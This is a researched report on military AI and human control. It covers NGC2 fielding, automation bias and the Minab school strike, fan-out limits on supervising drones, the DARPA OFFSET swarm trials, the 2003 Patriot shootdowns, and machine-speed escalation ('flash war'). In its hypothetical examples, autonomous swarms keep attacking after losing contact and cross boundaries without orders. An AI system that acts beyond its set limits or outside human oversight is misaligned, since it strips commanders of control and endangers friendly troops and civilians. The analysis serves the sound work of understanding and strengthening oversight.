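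Senior Army officials called the exercise a success but said some of the hardware performed poorly in the heat. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, described the system as "functional but not optimized" and expected to spend another year refining how soldiers fight with it. These judgments come from the service that is buying NGC2. They support the claim that a division can run the system, but they don't establish how much faster or better commanders decide with it.

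III Armored Corps, based at Fort Hood in Texas, is the first unit to replace an older network with the new baseline under the Army's combined fielding plan. It is turning in equipment from the Warfighter Information Network-Tactical, which the Army began fielding in 2004. The replacements include satellite antennas that soldiers can use away from vehicles, tools that manage network traffic automatically, and servers that process data in the field. Smaller equipment also lets a command post pack up and move before an enemy finds it. The corps will not have the full shared picture the Army has promised until the data and application layers arrive.

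I Corps, a Pacific-focused headquarters based in Washington state, is getting all four layers, and software deliveries were under way in October. Its units may be thousands of miles apart and have poor communications, so fielding the system there will test whether headquarters can keep working from the same information when some of them lose contact. *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end* (Williams, 2026) reported that, as of June, the Army planned to have two divisions working together on NGC2 by the end of 2026. The head of the formation responsible for fielding NGC2 said that the pace of the wider rollout depends on the resources available (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

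### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An officer might attack a truck that the software has mislabeled as a missile launcher, or overlook a real launcher because the software raised no alarm. The second mistake can be harder to prevent because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look.

In high-stakes settings, people accept demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time, according to research cited by Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They also cite a 2024 review of studies, which found that people working with AI can outperform people alone, but in their reading, that advantage fades once people stop checking the AI's output.

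The older Maven figures can illustrate how much the checking matters. Suppose software identifies 60 of 100 vehicles correctly and analysts accept all 60 of those answers. The analysts also accept a share, *a*, of the 40 wrong answers. When they reject one, they identify the vehicle themselves and are right 84 percent of the time. The number of correct identifications is then:

60 + 40 × (1 − a) × 0.84

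| Wrong answers that analysts accept | Correct identifications out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 94 |
| 60 percent | 73 |
| 80 percent | 67 |
| All | 60 |

The same analysts working alone would get 84 right. In this example, the software improves their accuracy only if they reject at least 71 percent of its wrong answers. Real teams might do worse than the table suggests, because a vehicle that confuses the software may also be hard for a person. But analysts with software may get through many more images, and a commander might accept lower accuracy for a first search, though would be much less willing to when approving a strike.

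Using the same software everywhere adds a danger that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call algorithmic monoculture. If two brigades identify vehicles independently and each is wrong 10 percent of the time, both will be wrong about the same vehicle 1 percent of the time. If both instead accept the answers of one program with the same error rate, both will be wrong 10 percent of the time.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also argue that commanders who repeatedly defer to software lose practice in judging uncertain situations. They base this mainly on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that commanders develop such judgment through experience. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a decline might take years to appear. The F-15 pilots told RAND that Link 16 left them more time to decide, which is some evidence against the argument. But Link 16 showed them where aircraft were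 and left them to choose what to do, while planning software can also recommend an action.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran campaign, U.S. missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during morning classes. Ведомости's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of American reporting, reports more than 150 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

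The Pentagon investigated, but by July the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Most public information about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials. Satellite images and verified video independently support some of it, including the building's change of use and the presence of American Tomahawk cruise missiles.

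#### The old target data

The school building once belonged to a neighboring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy. The New York Times found from satellite images that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Later images showed three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labeled the building a military target when U.S. Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, received the data. Officers there used it to create the strike coordinates.

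An American intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the correct information about the school never reached the commanders or the people planning the strike, The Decoder reports in its summary of a Los Angeles Times article. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

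Similar errors happened long before the military had this kind of AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was stretched thin.

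#### The part that software played

The first reports mostly suggested that AI was not at fault. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who build target lists, and argued that software comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the mistake. Albergotti wrote that AI mostly helped to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab had probably been on a list for years.

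In September, reports of the Pentagon's inquiry added over-reliance on AI to the causes of the strike on an Iranian primary school. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on targets, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese report on the American coverage. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

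The March and September accounts are compatible. The record was wrong years before the campaign, and none of these accounts establishes that Maven or Claude put the school on the target list. But if staff believed that Maven would catch an old record, they had less reason to check for one themselves. This is a form of automation bias in which people treat the lack of an alarm as reassurance. The headline of *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) overstates the finding, since the article also lists outdated intelligence and staffing cuts.

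#### The human review

People had several chances to correct the record. Central Command officers are responsible for checking the information they receive. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with newer images or other data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Albergotti's sources said reviewers would also have looked over targets in the last day or two before the strike. With only outdated information, they would have had little reason to suspect that a target was a school.

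The most serious allegation about the review is that senior commanders bypassed warnings. Sources told CNN that critical databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of them attributed the bypassing to "expediency", because commanders were hurrying to supply targets as the war began. If that account is right, some people expected software to warn them about old data while others had warnings and did not act on them, and a more accurate image detector would have fixed neither problem.

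U.S. procedures also include target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether Central Command carried it out for Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career and said that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the work.

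Public evidence suggests most strongly that an old record labeled the school a military target and the people responsible did not verify it. Disconnected databases kept the correction from reaching them, and misplaced trust in Maven probably made them less likely to check. How much each factor contributed is uncertain. Investigators questioned in March did not yet know whether the Defense Intelligence Agency had newer information, and a full public report could change this assessment.

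### Does approval amount to control?

On September 16, 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. They were concerned that software now helps identify and recommend targets while leaving people less time to intervene, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Their concern applied both to software that advises officers and to weapons that can choose and attack targets themselves.

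The hearing took place before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the House of Representatives. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Human Rights Watch had already warned in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that militaries were bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians.

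None of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon. U.S. targeting doctrine makes military commanders responsible for deciding whether to strike and for distinguishing military objects from civilian ones. Albergotti found in March that neither the military nor Palantir had shown any wish to remove people from the process altogether. The critics could accept all of this and still object that a commander with the authority to refuse a strike can lack the time or information to know they should.

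Suppose software suggests 1,000 targets a day and ten reviewers are on duty at all times. Each suggestion then gets about 14 minutes of one reviewer's time. That may be enough to confirm that a missile launcher is still in a field, but probably not to compare years of satellite images, search public records and ask another agency about a building. Planners can check fixed targets long before a war, but those checks go out of date.

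Reviewers of the Minab target needed a source separate from the old record, such as a recent image or the 2019 note. Extra time spent rereading that record would not have helped much. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, so such a check might have caught the conflict. Someone would still have had to hold the strike while an analyst looked into the warning.

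## How many autonomous machines one person can follow

A reviewer with 14 minutes for each suggested target can at least consider the targets one at a time, but someone directing a group of drones has to keep up with all of them at once, and any drone may need help while they are busy with another. How many drones one person can manage depends on what they have to do for each one, how often, and for how long.

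### Approving, supervising and setting the task

Suppose 2nd Brigade sends ten armed drones to search the wood for the enemy tanks. The drones are autonomous, meaning they choose some of their own actions once activated, but the brigade still has to decide how much to leave to them.

The operator might have to approve every attack. A drone that finds a tank sends back an image and circles until the operator answers. People often call this having a human "in the loop". The drones can attack only as fast as one person can examine the images.

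A supervising operator, known as a human "on the loop", can intervene but doesn't have to. For example, a drone might warn that it will attack in 20 seconds and then do so unless the operator stops it. An operator who spends those 20 seconds looking at another drone has in effect allowed the attack without knowing about it.

The brigade could also limit the operator's role to entering the search area, the permitted targets and a time limit before launch. The drones would then carry out the task on their own. The Pentagon is paying for software that would make such orders easier to give. DIU, its office for adopting commercial technology, wants operators to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language. That requirement leaves open whether someone must also approve each attack.

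One mission can combine these arrangements. Swarmer, a Ukrainian company, makes software that coordinates drones in combat. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, its developers leave the decision to strike to the operator, while the software decides how to use the drones. DroneXL (2025) reports that the software also determines which drone drops its bombs and when. The operator is therefore in the loop for only some decisions, so "in the loop" means little unless it refers to a specific decision.

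### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of robots one person can operate "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to put it right. The formula combines the two:

machines per operator = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

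If a drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 15, one operator can manage 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones. While the first drone flies alone, the operator has time to help the other four before the first needs attention again. If a drone can fly alone for only 10 seconds and each intervention takes 20, the formula gives 1.5, which rounds down to one drone.

Drones tend to need attention more often and for longer in combat. A drone photographing a quiet riverbank may need nobody for several minutes. In *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones on inspection flights, each drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. In combat, the enemy may jam a drone's link, shoot down the drone next to it or move the tanks it was following, and after any of these events it can no longer safely fly alone. Interventions also take longer because the operator first has to work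 out what happened, such as whether a silent drone has lost its link or crashed.

Five drones are too many for one operator even when the formula gives five. Each drone in that example needs 15 seconds of attention in every 75, so five drones occupy the operator completely. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Three drones would keep this operator busy 60 percent of the time and four would do so 80 percent of the time, so three is safer.

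The simple formula also assumes that no drone ever waits. In practice two drones may need help together, and one has to wait while the operator deals with the other. A drone may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong, which Cummings and Mitchell count as a loss of situational awareness. They add both delays to the interaction time:

machines per operator = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

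Suppose each time a drone needs help, it waits an average of 5 seconds for its turn and 10 seconds for the operator to notice. The operator who could manage five drones without these delays can now manage 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3. Cummings and Mitchell offer the corrected figure as an upper limit, so the real number may be lower.

One simulation tested how including waiting time changes predictions of the number of drones one operator can supervise. Each participant supervised four drones attacking enemy air defenses. The drones flew planned routes, and participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened and sometimes had to arm and fire the weapons. Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 percent, for example from ten to about three. Most of the waiting happened because operators lost awareness of the situation, not because drones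 were queuing for their attention.

Other experiments also point to fairly small numbers. In those that Cummings and Mitchell reviewed, people controlled one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood related the number of robots to how long each stays active and how long a person spends on it. The benefit of adding robots in their search task leveled off at about eight, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). That later study of large swarms found no such plateau in some tasks.

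### Commanding a swarm as one unit

Fan-out assumes that each machine needs its own share of attention. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) explains that the operator's work then grows in proportion to the number of robots, or faster if the robots must cooperate. For example, when two robots push the corners of a box, the operator has to keep switching between them so that the box moves straight.

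A swarm is a group of autonomous machines that coordinate with one another and take orders as a group, so the operator's workload need not grow with the number of machines. If software divides up a wood and assigns the routes, ordering 50 drones to search it takes about as much effort as ordering ten. An operator who can handle five independent units could in principle direct 100 drones if each unit were a swarm of 20.

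The operator gives up detail in return. Suppose one symbol with a count beside it represents 20 drones over the wood, and the count drops to 17. The operator knows that three drones are gone but may not know which parts of the wood they were searching. Unless the software marks those parts as unsearched, they look the same on the map as places where drones found nothing. If the tanks are in one of them, the operator could wrongly conclude from the COP that the area is clear.

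In *From One to Many* (2024), people worked with subgroups of a robot swarm, and their mental load was higher when the active subgroup was larger. Group commands reduce the mental load that each added machine puts on the operator, but they don't remove it.

### The OFFSET exercises

The best evidence on large swarms comes from OFFSET, a program of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Between 2017 and 2021, two teams of companies and universities built swarms of small drones and wheeled robots and tested them in mock towns where American soldiers practice urban fighting. The robots had to find and secure a high-value target. Printed codes on walls and boxes stood for bombs, enemy fighters, civilians and clues.

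Taranta and colleagues report that at the last exercise, in November 2021, one user of Northrop Grumman's system controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, measured how hard its operators were working. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can.

Their operator, the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a model of the town. The commander started the phases of a plan the team had written beforehand and added orders, such as surveying a building. Software then chose nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle found its own route. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the job to a quarterback choosing a play and making small changes to it.

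On November 16, one commander began a two-hour shift with 91 real vehicles and later added 30 simulated ones. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles, at least 12 of them simulated, but they may not all have been active at once. Larger real fleets took part on other days, but there were network failures or two commanders shared the work.

The team estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3 percent, crossed the threshold for overload, but the share was 16 percent during the first 35 minutes on November 16, while important visitors watched.

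Vehicles often blocked one another because so many had to leave a small launch area with imprecise GPS positions. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) studies this problem in detail. The vehicles could usually clear a blockage themselves if the commander waited, but with visitors watching, the commander stepped in early, and workload rose. The highest workload estimate of the shift came as the commander tried to work out which drones were still blocked and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or the simulated enemy had disabled them. The group display had not made this clear enough.

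Choosing vehicles individually was also hard work. One commander felt "red lined" when the software's automatic choice was unreliable and they had to pick vehicles by hand for every order. At one point, the software was assigning real and simulated drones interchangeably, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered people in the launch area.

The longest overload in the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds on November 17, as the team struggled with a faulty network and restarted with only 30 simulated vehicles. At other times, position reports arrived at least half a minute late. The commanders were "flying blind," as one put it, and kept giving orders even though neither their display nor the software assigning the vehicles had accurate positions.

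These results make it credible that a trained person can direct about 100 small robots, but the commanders had several advantages. Both had helped develop the system over four years. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and passed on requests. The printed codes were much easier to recognize than a camouflaged tank. Live video might help with real targets, but in earlier exercises it was of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the network could carry few of them.

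The workload estimates also lack a direct measure of visual workload. Watching the display was probably a large part of the job, but the headset could not track the commander's eyes, so the team estimated this part from a model of someone supervising one large drone. More importantly, workload is different from awareness, because a commander can feel comfortable while being wrong about where half the swarm is.

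### Trials and announcements since 2025

Troops have used Swarmer's software in combat much more than the OFFSET systems, but with fewer drones at a time. Its founder, Serhii Kupriienko, told Defense One (2025) that Ukrainian troops had used it in more than 70,000 operations and that it cut the crew for a mission from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and a drone operator. The total doesn't show how many drones they flew together.

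Ukrainian officers described tests with up to 25 drones, DroneXL reported, while Kupriienko was aiming for more than 100. With a crew of three, 25 drones is about eight per person. Kupriienko said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025) that one operator could potentially control 20 or more, but that the numbers were lower in practice. The main limit was physically preparing the drones, which better software does little to speed up. Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces* reports that early missions also overloaded the networks.

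Some of the larger figures are software capacities or predictions. Swarmer's software could accept connections from 690 units at once, Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports, but nobody has shown one person directing that many. In dev.ua's *Swarms of hundreds of drones, controlled by a single operator*, the Ukrainian politician Roman Kostenko predicted that such swarms could patrol the front in 2026. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields and calls the current technology "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" instead.

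Interceptor drones, which chase and hit other drones in flight, show how much the task affects the number of machines one person can follow. RBC-Ukraine's *One operator, multiple drones* (2026) reported in April that several Ukrainian companies were developing ways for one person to control many interceptors. When Euromaidan Press published *Ukraine's $1,200 drone is getting an upgrade*, one pilot still flew one interceptor. During the final approach to a moving target, an interceptor with little autonomy needs almost constant attention, so the fan-out formula gives a number close to one.

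The Pentagon launched its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge in January 2026 to find software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet. It announced progress in November but gave no number of vehicles and will publish results only when the challenge ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). InternetUA reported that the American company Shield AI announced a flight test in Oklahoma in June, in which its software rerouted two types of drone and reassigned targets among them without human help. That test is evidence about how much the drones can do alone, not how well a person can follow them.

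| Effort | Result in trials or combat | Aim or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OFFSET, Raytheon BBN team, 2021 | One commander deployed 103 vehicles in a shift, some of them simulated | |
| OFFSET, Northrop Grumman team, 2021 | One user controlled 174 vehicles | Hundreds per operator |
| Swarmer, 2025 | Tests with up to 25 drones; crews of three | More than 100 drones |
| Ukrainian interceptors, 2026 | One drone per pilot | Several per pilot |
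| Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, 2026 | No published numbers | One operator for a mixed fleet |

### Taking over from the machine

Machines with more autonomy can run alone for longer, so the fan-out formula allows more of them per person. But that person also has less reason to keep track of each one. The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who supervise an automated process. If they must suddenly take over, they may need to relearn the situation before they can act, when they have the least time to do so.

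Cummings and Mitchell found evidence that operators lose awareness even when drones are highly automated. In one version of their simulation, operators had to step in only for exceptions, which should have removed most of the queuing because few drones would need help at once. Delays in noticing problems still cut the predicted number of drones per operator by 36 percent compared with the simple formula. People can miss problems when they have too much work, or when they have too little and become bored or complacent.

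*FleetScape* measures how long a takeover lasts. When a drone gave a collision warning or lost GPS, people took about 33 seconds to fly it by hand, and the researchers added 5 seconds for grasping the situation. In 38 seconds, the enemy reconnaissance drone from the river attack would fly 1.9 kilometers. The 5 seconds may be optimistic for combat, where a supervisor may get no warning that shows which drone to look at and has to discover the problem first. Cummings and Mitchell say this can take from seconds to minutes.

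Both studies examine delay. They don't measure whether people fly worse after months of letting software fly for them, although Cummings and Mitchell list loss of skill among the known drawbacks of automation. The OFFSET results don't settle the matter either, because none of the workload estimates was low enough to count as underload. The exercise therefore didn't test someone who watches a screen for hours while little happens and then has a minute to act.

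### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Crews of the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defense missile system faced roughly that situation during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Within two weeks, they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait before dawn on March 23, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Their computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and their screen showed one coming straight at them.

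The computer identified missiles partly by flight path. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The battery's crew checked the track with identification friend or foe (IFF) and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the two airmen. The battery also had not loaded the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its crew therefore took the lack of a reply as support for what the computer already showed.

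The crew had almost nothing else to check it against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, and they had no data link to the wider air picture. Investigators thought the crew would probably have recognized the track as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF if they had had a better view of the airspace. This is some of the clearest evidence that a COP can save lives, although it rests on the investigators' judgment of what the crew would have done.

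The crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, gives a time of three minutes from classification to the Tornado's destruction, which may cover a longer stretch of the same events. If the crew had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. But the U.S. Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on spotting false alarms. Waiting would also have seemed dangerous to people who believed a missile was about to hit them.

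U.S. Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed the rules themselves among the causes, along with the classification criteria, firing doctrine, training, the battery's isolation, IFF procedures, the fault on the Tornado, aircraft routes and misleading instructions to aircrews. The British list is more useful because most of the problems on it would have existed even if the transponder had worked.

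A person decided to fire, so by the usual label there was a human in the loop. The crew had only one threatening track to judge, far fewer than any limit from the fan-out formula. Their control was still weak because nearly everything they knew about the track came from the computer whose classification they were supposed to check.

A day later, an American F-16 pilot over Iraq fired at a Patriot radar that had locked onto the jet, destroying the radar's antenna without hurting its crew. The Air Force insisted that this was an accident, but one F-16 pilot complained that Patriots had been locking onto American jets regularly, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

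On April 2, a Patriot shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over southern Iraq and killed its pilot. Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command center all mistook the fighter for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). A second opinion might have saved the Tornado crew, but in this case, as with the target in Minab, more reviewers would have helped only if one of them had separate evidence.

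## How action at machine speed would disrupt the shared picture

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to question what their screen showed. A swarm that revises its plan every half second would do so 120 times in that minute. Military writers use the term "machine speed" for sensing, deciding and acting too fast for a person to review each step. At that pace, a common operational picture (COP) can mislead its users even if every report behind it was true when a machine sent it.

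### From a late display to a late order

Suppose 2nd Brigade sends a swarm of 40 armed drones into the wood to find and attack the enemy tanks. The drones share what their cameras detect, and their onboard software divides up the search and assigns targets. The brigade staff follow the swarm on the COP, which refreshes every 10 seconds, and the commander can radio orders to the drones.

Between refreshes, the drones' displayed tasks go out of date as well as their positions. A symbol labeled "searching" may represent drones that began attacking eight seconds ago.

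A faster display would correct the drones' positions but wouldn't explain their movements. Suppose eight drones turn north. They may be chasing a tank, avoiding a jammer or coming back for fresh batteries. If a company of soldiers turned north, an officer could make a good guess at the reason from their training, or call their commander and ask. The reason for the drones' turn exists only as assignments in the swarm's software. Sending all 40 assignments twice a second would take 80 messages a second, which is more than half of what Link 16 can carry and more than any officer could read. Without knowing the assignments, the staff can perceive where the drones are but can't reliably project where they will go next.

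When the enemy jams the radio link, a drone that depends on a remote pilot is of little use, but an autonomous one can carry on. *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’* (Harper, 2026) reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described this happening in Ukraine. Some first-person-view drones there now use computer vision to keep flying at a target after losing GPS or their link. The Atlantic Council's *AI and autonomy on the modern battlefield* advises U.S. forces to expect their own systems to work with jammed or intermittent links. Autonomy makes the drones better weapons, but it also means they can keep changing the battlefield after they stop reporting what they do. The staff can't tell from a frozen symbol on the shared picture whether a swarm is dead or still attacking, and an order to stop may not reach it.

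After three minutes without a link, headquarters and the swarm have different pictures. The COP still shows four tanks in the wood, but the swarm has destroyed two of them and its map shows only the other two. Meanwhile, one of 2nd Brigade's patrols has entered the eastern edge of the wood and appears on the COP but not on the swarm's map. The brigade may waste artillery shells on the two wrecks, and the swarm may attack the patrol.

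Jamming could also split the swarm. If each half records the other as lost, both may attack the same tank and leave the rest of the wood unsearched. When the links come back, software has to merge these records, and one tank may appear as two symbols.

Finally, the commander's order arrives, sending the swarm to attack tanks in a clearing that the tanks left two minutes ago. If the software follows the order literally, it pulls drones away from real targets to search empty ground. If it looks for the tanks elsewhere, it is interpreting what the commander wanted and may be wrong. A company commander in the same position would use the intent behind the order, as mission command encourages. Meanwhile, the brigade commander, seeing no result on the screen, may send a second order to correct the first, which may also arrive too late.

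### Which changes matter

In this example, the swarm makes a new plan every half second, so it makes 20 plans in the 10 seconds between display refreshes. If the commander takes two minutes to decide, it makes another 240. Because the display may already have been almost 10 seconds old when the commander looked at it, the order could be based on a situation about 260 plans old. Refreshing the display every second would shorten the total delay by only about nine seconds, because most of the delay comes from the commander's decision.

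Replanning matters to the commander only when it changes something the commander needs to decide, so these figures are less alarming than they look. Most replanning is minor, such as two drones swapping routes around a tree. Soldiers also adjust their movements every few seconds, and brigade commanders don't track each adjustment. The commander needs to know whether the tanks are still in the wood, whether the drones are nearing the patrol, and whether enough drones are left to complete the mission.

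Suppose that a share *p* of the new plans changes one of these things, and that each plan is equally likely to do so. The chance of at least one important change while the commander is deciding is:

1 − (1 − p)²⁴⁰

| Share of plans that matter to the commander | Average time between important changes | Chance of one during a two-minute decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50 seconds | 91 percent |
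| 1 in 1,000 | 8 minutes 20 seconds | 21 percent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 minutes | 2 percent |

A swarm could therefore replan constantly and still leave the commander in control, if it rarely changed anything important. But important changes would come in clusters. The drones might search for 20 minutes without finding anything, then meet the tanks and change the whole situation within ten seconds. Orders would be out of date most often during the fighting, even if the average over the whole mission was low.

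The commander loses the most when the swarm makes a decision the commander should have made. If the tanks flee north and the drones follow them into 1st Brigade's area, software has decided to cross a boundary between two brigades. Whether it may do so depends on limits someone set in advance.

### When opposing machines react to each other

The enemy may have a swarm too. Suppose each side keeps 20 drones over the river and sets its software to maintain 10 percent more than the other side has. Both rules are cautious and defensive, but if one side launches two more drones, the other responds to the new total, and each response is larger than the last. After 25 responses, one side's software is calling for more than 200 drones, although nobody ordered a major air battle.

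Speed determines how long people have to notice the increase. If each response takes one minute, the increase takes 25 minutes. If an officer spends an hour approving each response, it takes just over a day, and somebody will probably ask what is going on. Speed does not cause the increase. If each side aimed for 10 percent fewer drones than the other, the totals would shrink, and machine speed would make them shrink faster.

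Machines might also misinterpret each other's behavior. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Laird, 2020) describes a government that eases its attacks to make room for negotiation. Enemy software that exploits every tactical opportunity may treat the lull as a chance to attack harder. The software could also classify a show of resolve as preparation to strike.

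Laird expects fear to add to the danger, because a government that could lose much of its force in minutes has a reason to strike before confirming a threat. One of Laird's examples is a future NATO attack on Russian air defenses and command centers in Kaliningrad. NATO might intend only to defeat Russia's conventional forces there, but some of those defenses also protect Russia's nuclear weapons, so Moscow could take the attack as the start of a strike on its nuclear arsenal.

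Even a collision could start trouble. Breaking Defense reports on a tabletop game by two U.S. research organizations, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. The center's report on the game argues that existing rules for avoiding collisions at sea and in the air are ambiguous or don't apply to uncrewed craft.

### The flash crash and the "flash war"

Financial markets have already had an accident of this kind. On May 6, 2010, a fall in U.S. share prices erased about a trillion dollars in market value within minutes, and most of it returned almost as quickly. According to the two U.S. market regulators, a large investor had started a program that sold futures contracts at a rate tied to trading volume. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so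 the program sold faster. An exchange's computers then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Specialists still dispute how much each factor contributed.

Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, fears a military equivalent of a market flash crash. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he called it a "flash war", in which opposing machines escalate a conflict faster than people can control it. Markets use circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too quickly, but he saw no way to call a timeout in a war. He had warned in Foreign Policy in 2018 that battlefields lack these fail-safes.

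In some respects, the comparison with the 2010 flash crash makes war look safer than it is. No authority governs both sides in a war the way an exchange governs everyone who trades on it. Traders who distrusted the prices could switch off their programs and wait, which a ship under missile attack can't do. Exchanges also canceled many of the most extreme trades afterward, whereas a missile strike can't be reversed.

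In other respects, the comparison with trading exaggerates the danger. Unlike a trade, which needs only a message, a physical attack needs a loaded weapon within range. A swarm that fights at machine speed will soon use up its batteries and explosives, giving people time to think while soldiers prepare the next one. Cyberattacks and jamming need little physical movement, so they are more like trading and more likely to produce something like a flash crash.

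More broadly, Scharre worries that software may handle ambiguous instructions badly. A government can tell an officer to use force in self-defense without starting a war, and the officer will have some idea of what that means. Scharre also cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Petrov knew that the system was new and doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing, and Petrov reported a malfunction. A program could check the radars too, but only if its designers had thought to include that step.

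### RAND's wargame

RAND explored these questions in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented China, the United States and its allies in a future where all of them had many autonomous weapons and China also had a central AI system to support its decisions. Junichi Fukuda recounts the game move by move for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan. Much of the game took place around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

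| Stage | China | United States and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Declares that it will impose its will on the region | A U.S. cyberattack cuts a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system, with little effect |
| Exercises | Watches | Hold large exercises near the islands with their ships' missile defenses on full automatic |
| Blockade | Follows its AI system's instruction to blockade one Japanese port with one destroyer | See no point in the move; the blockade fails |
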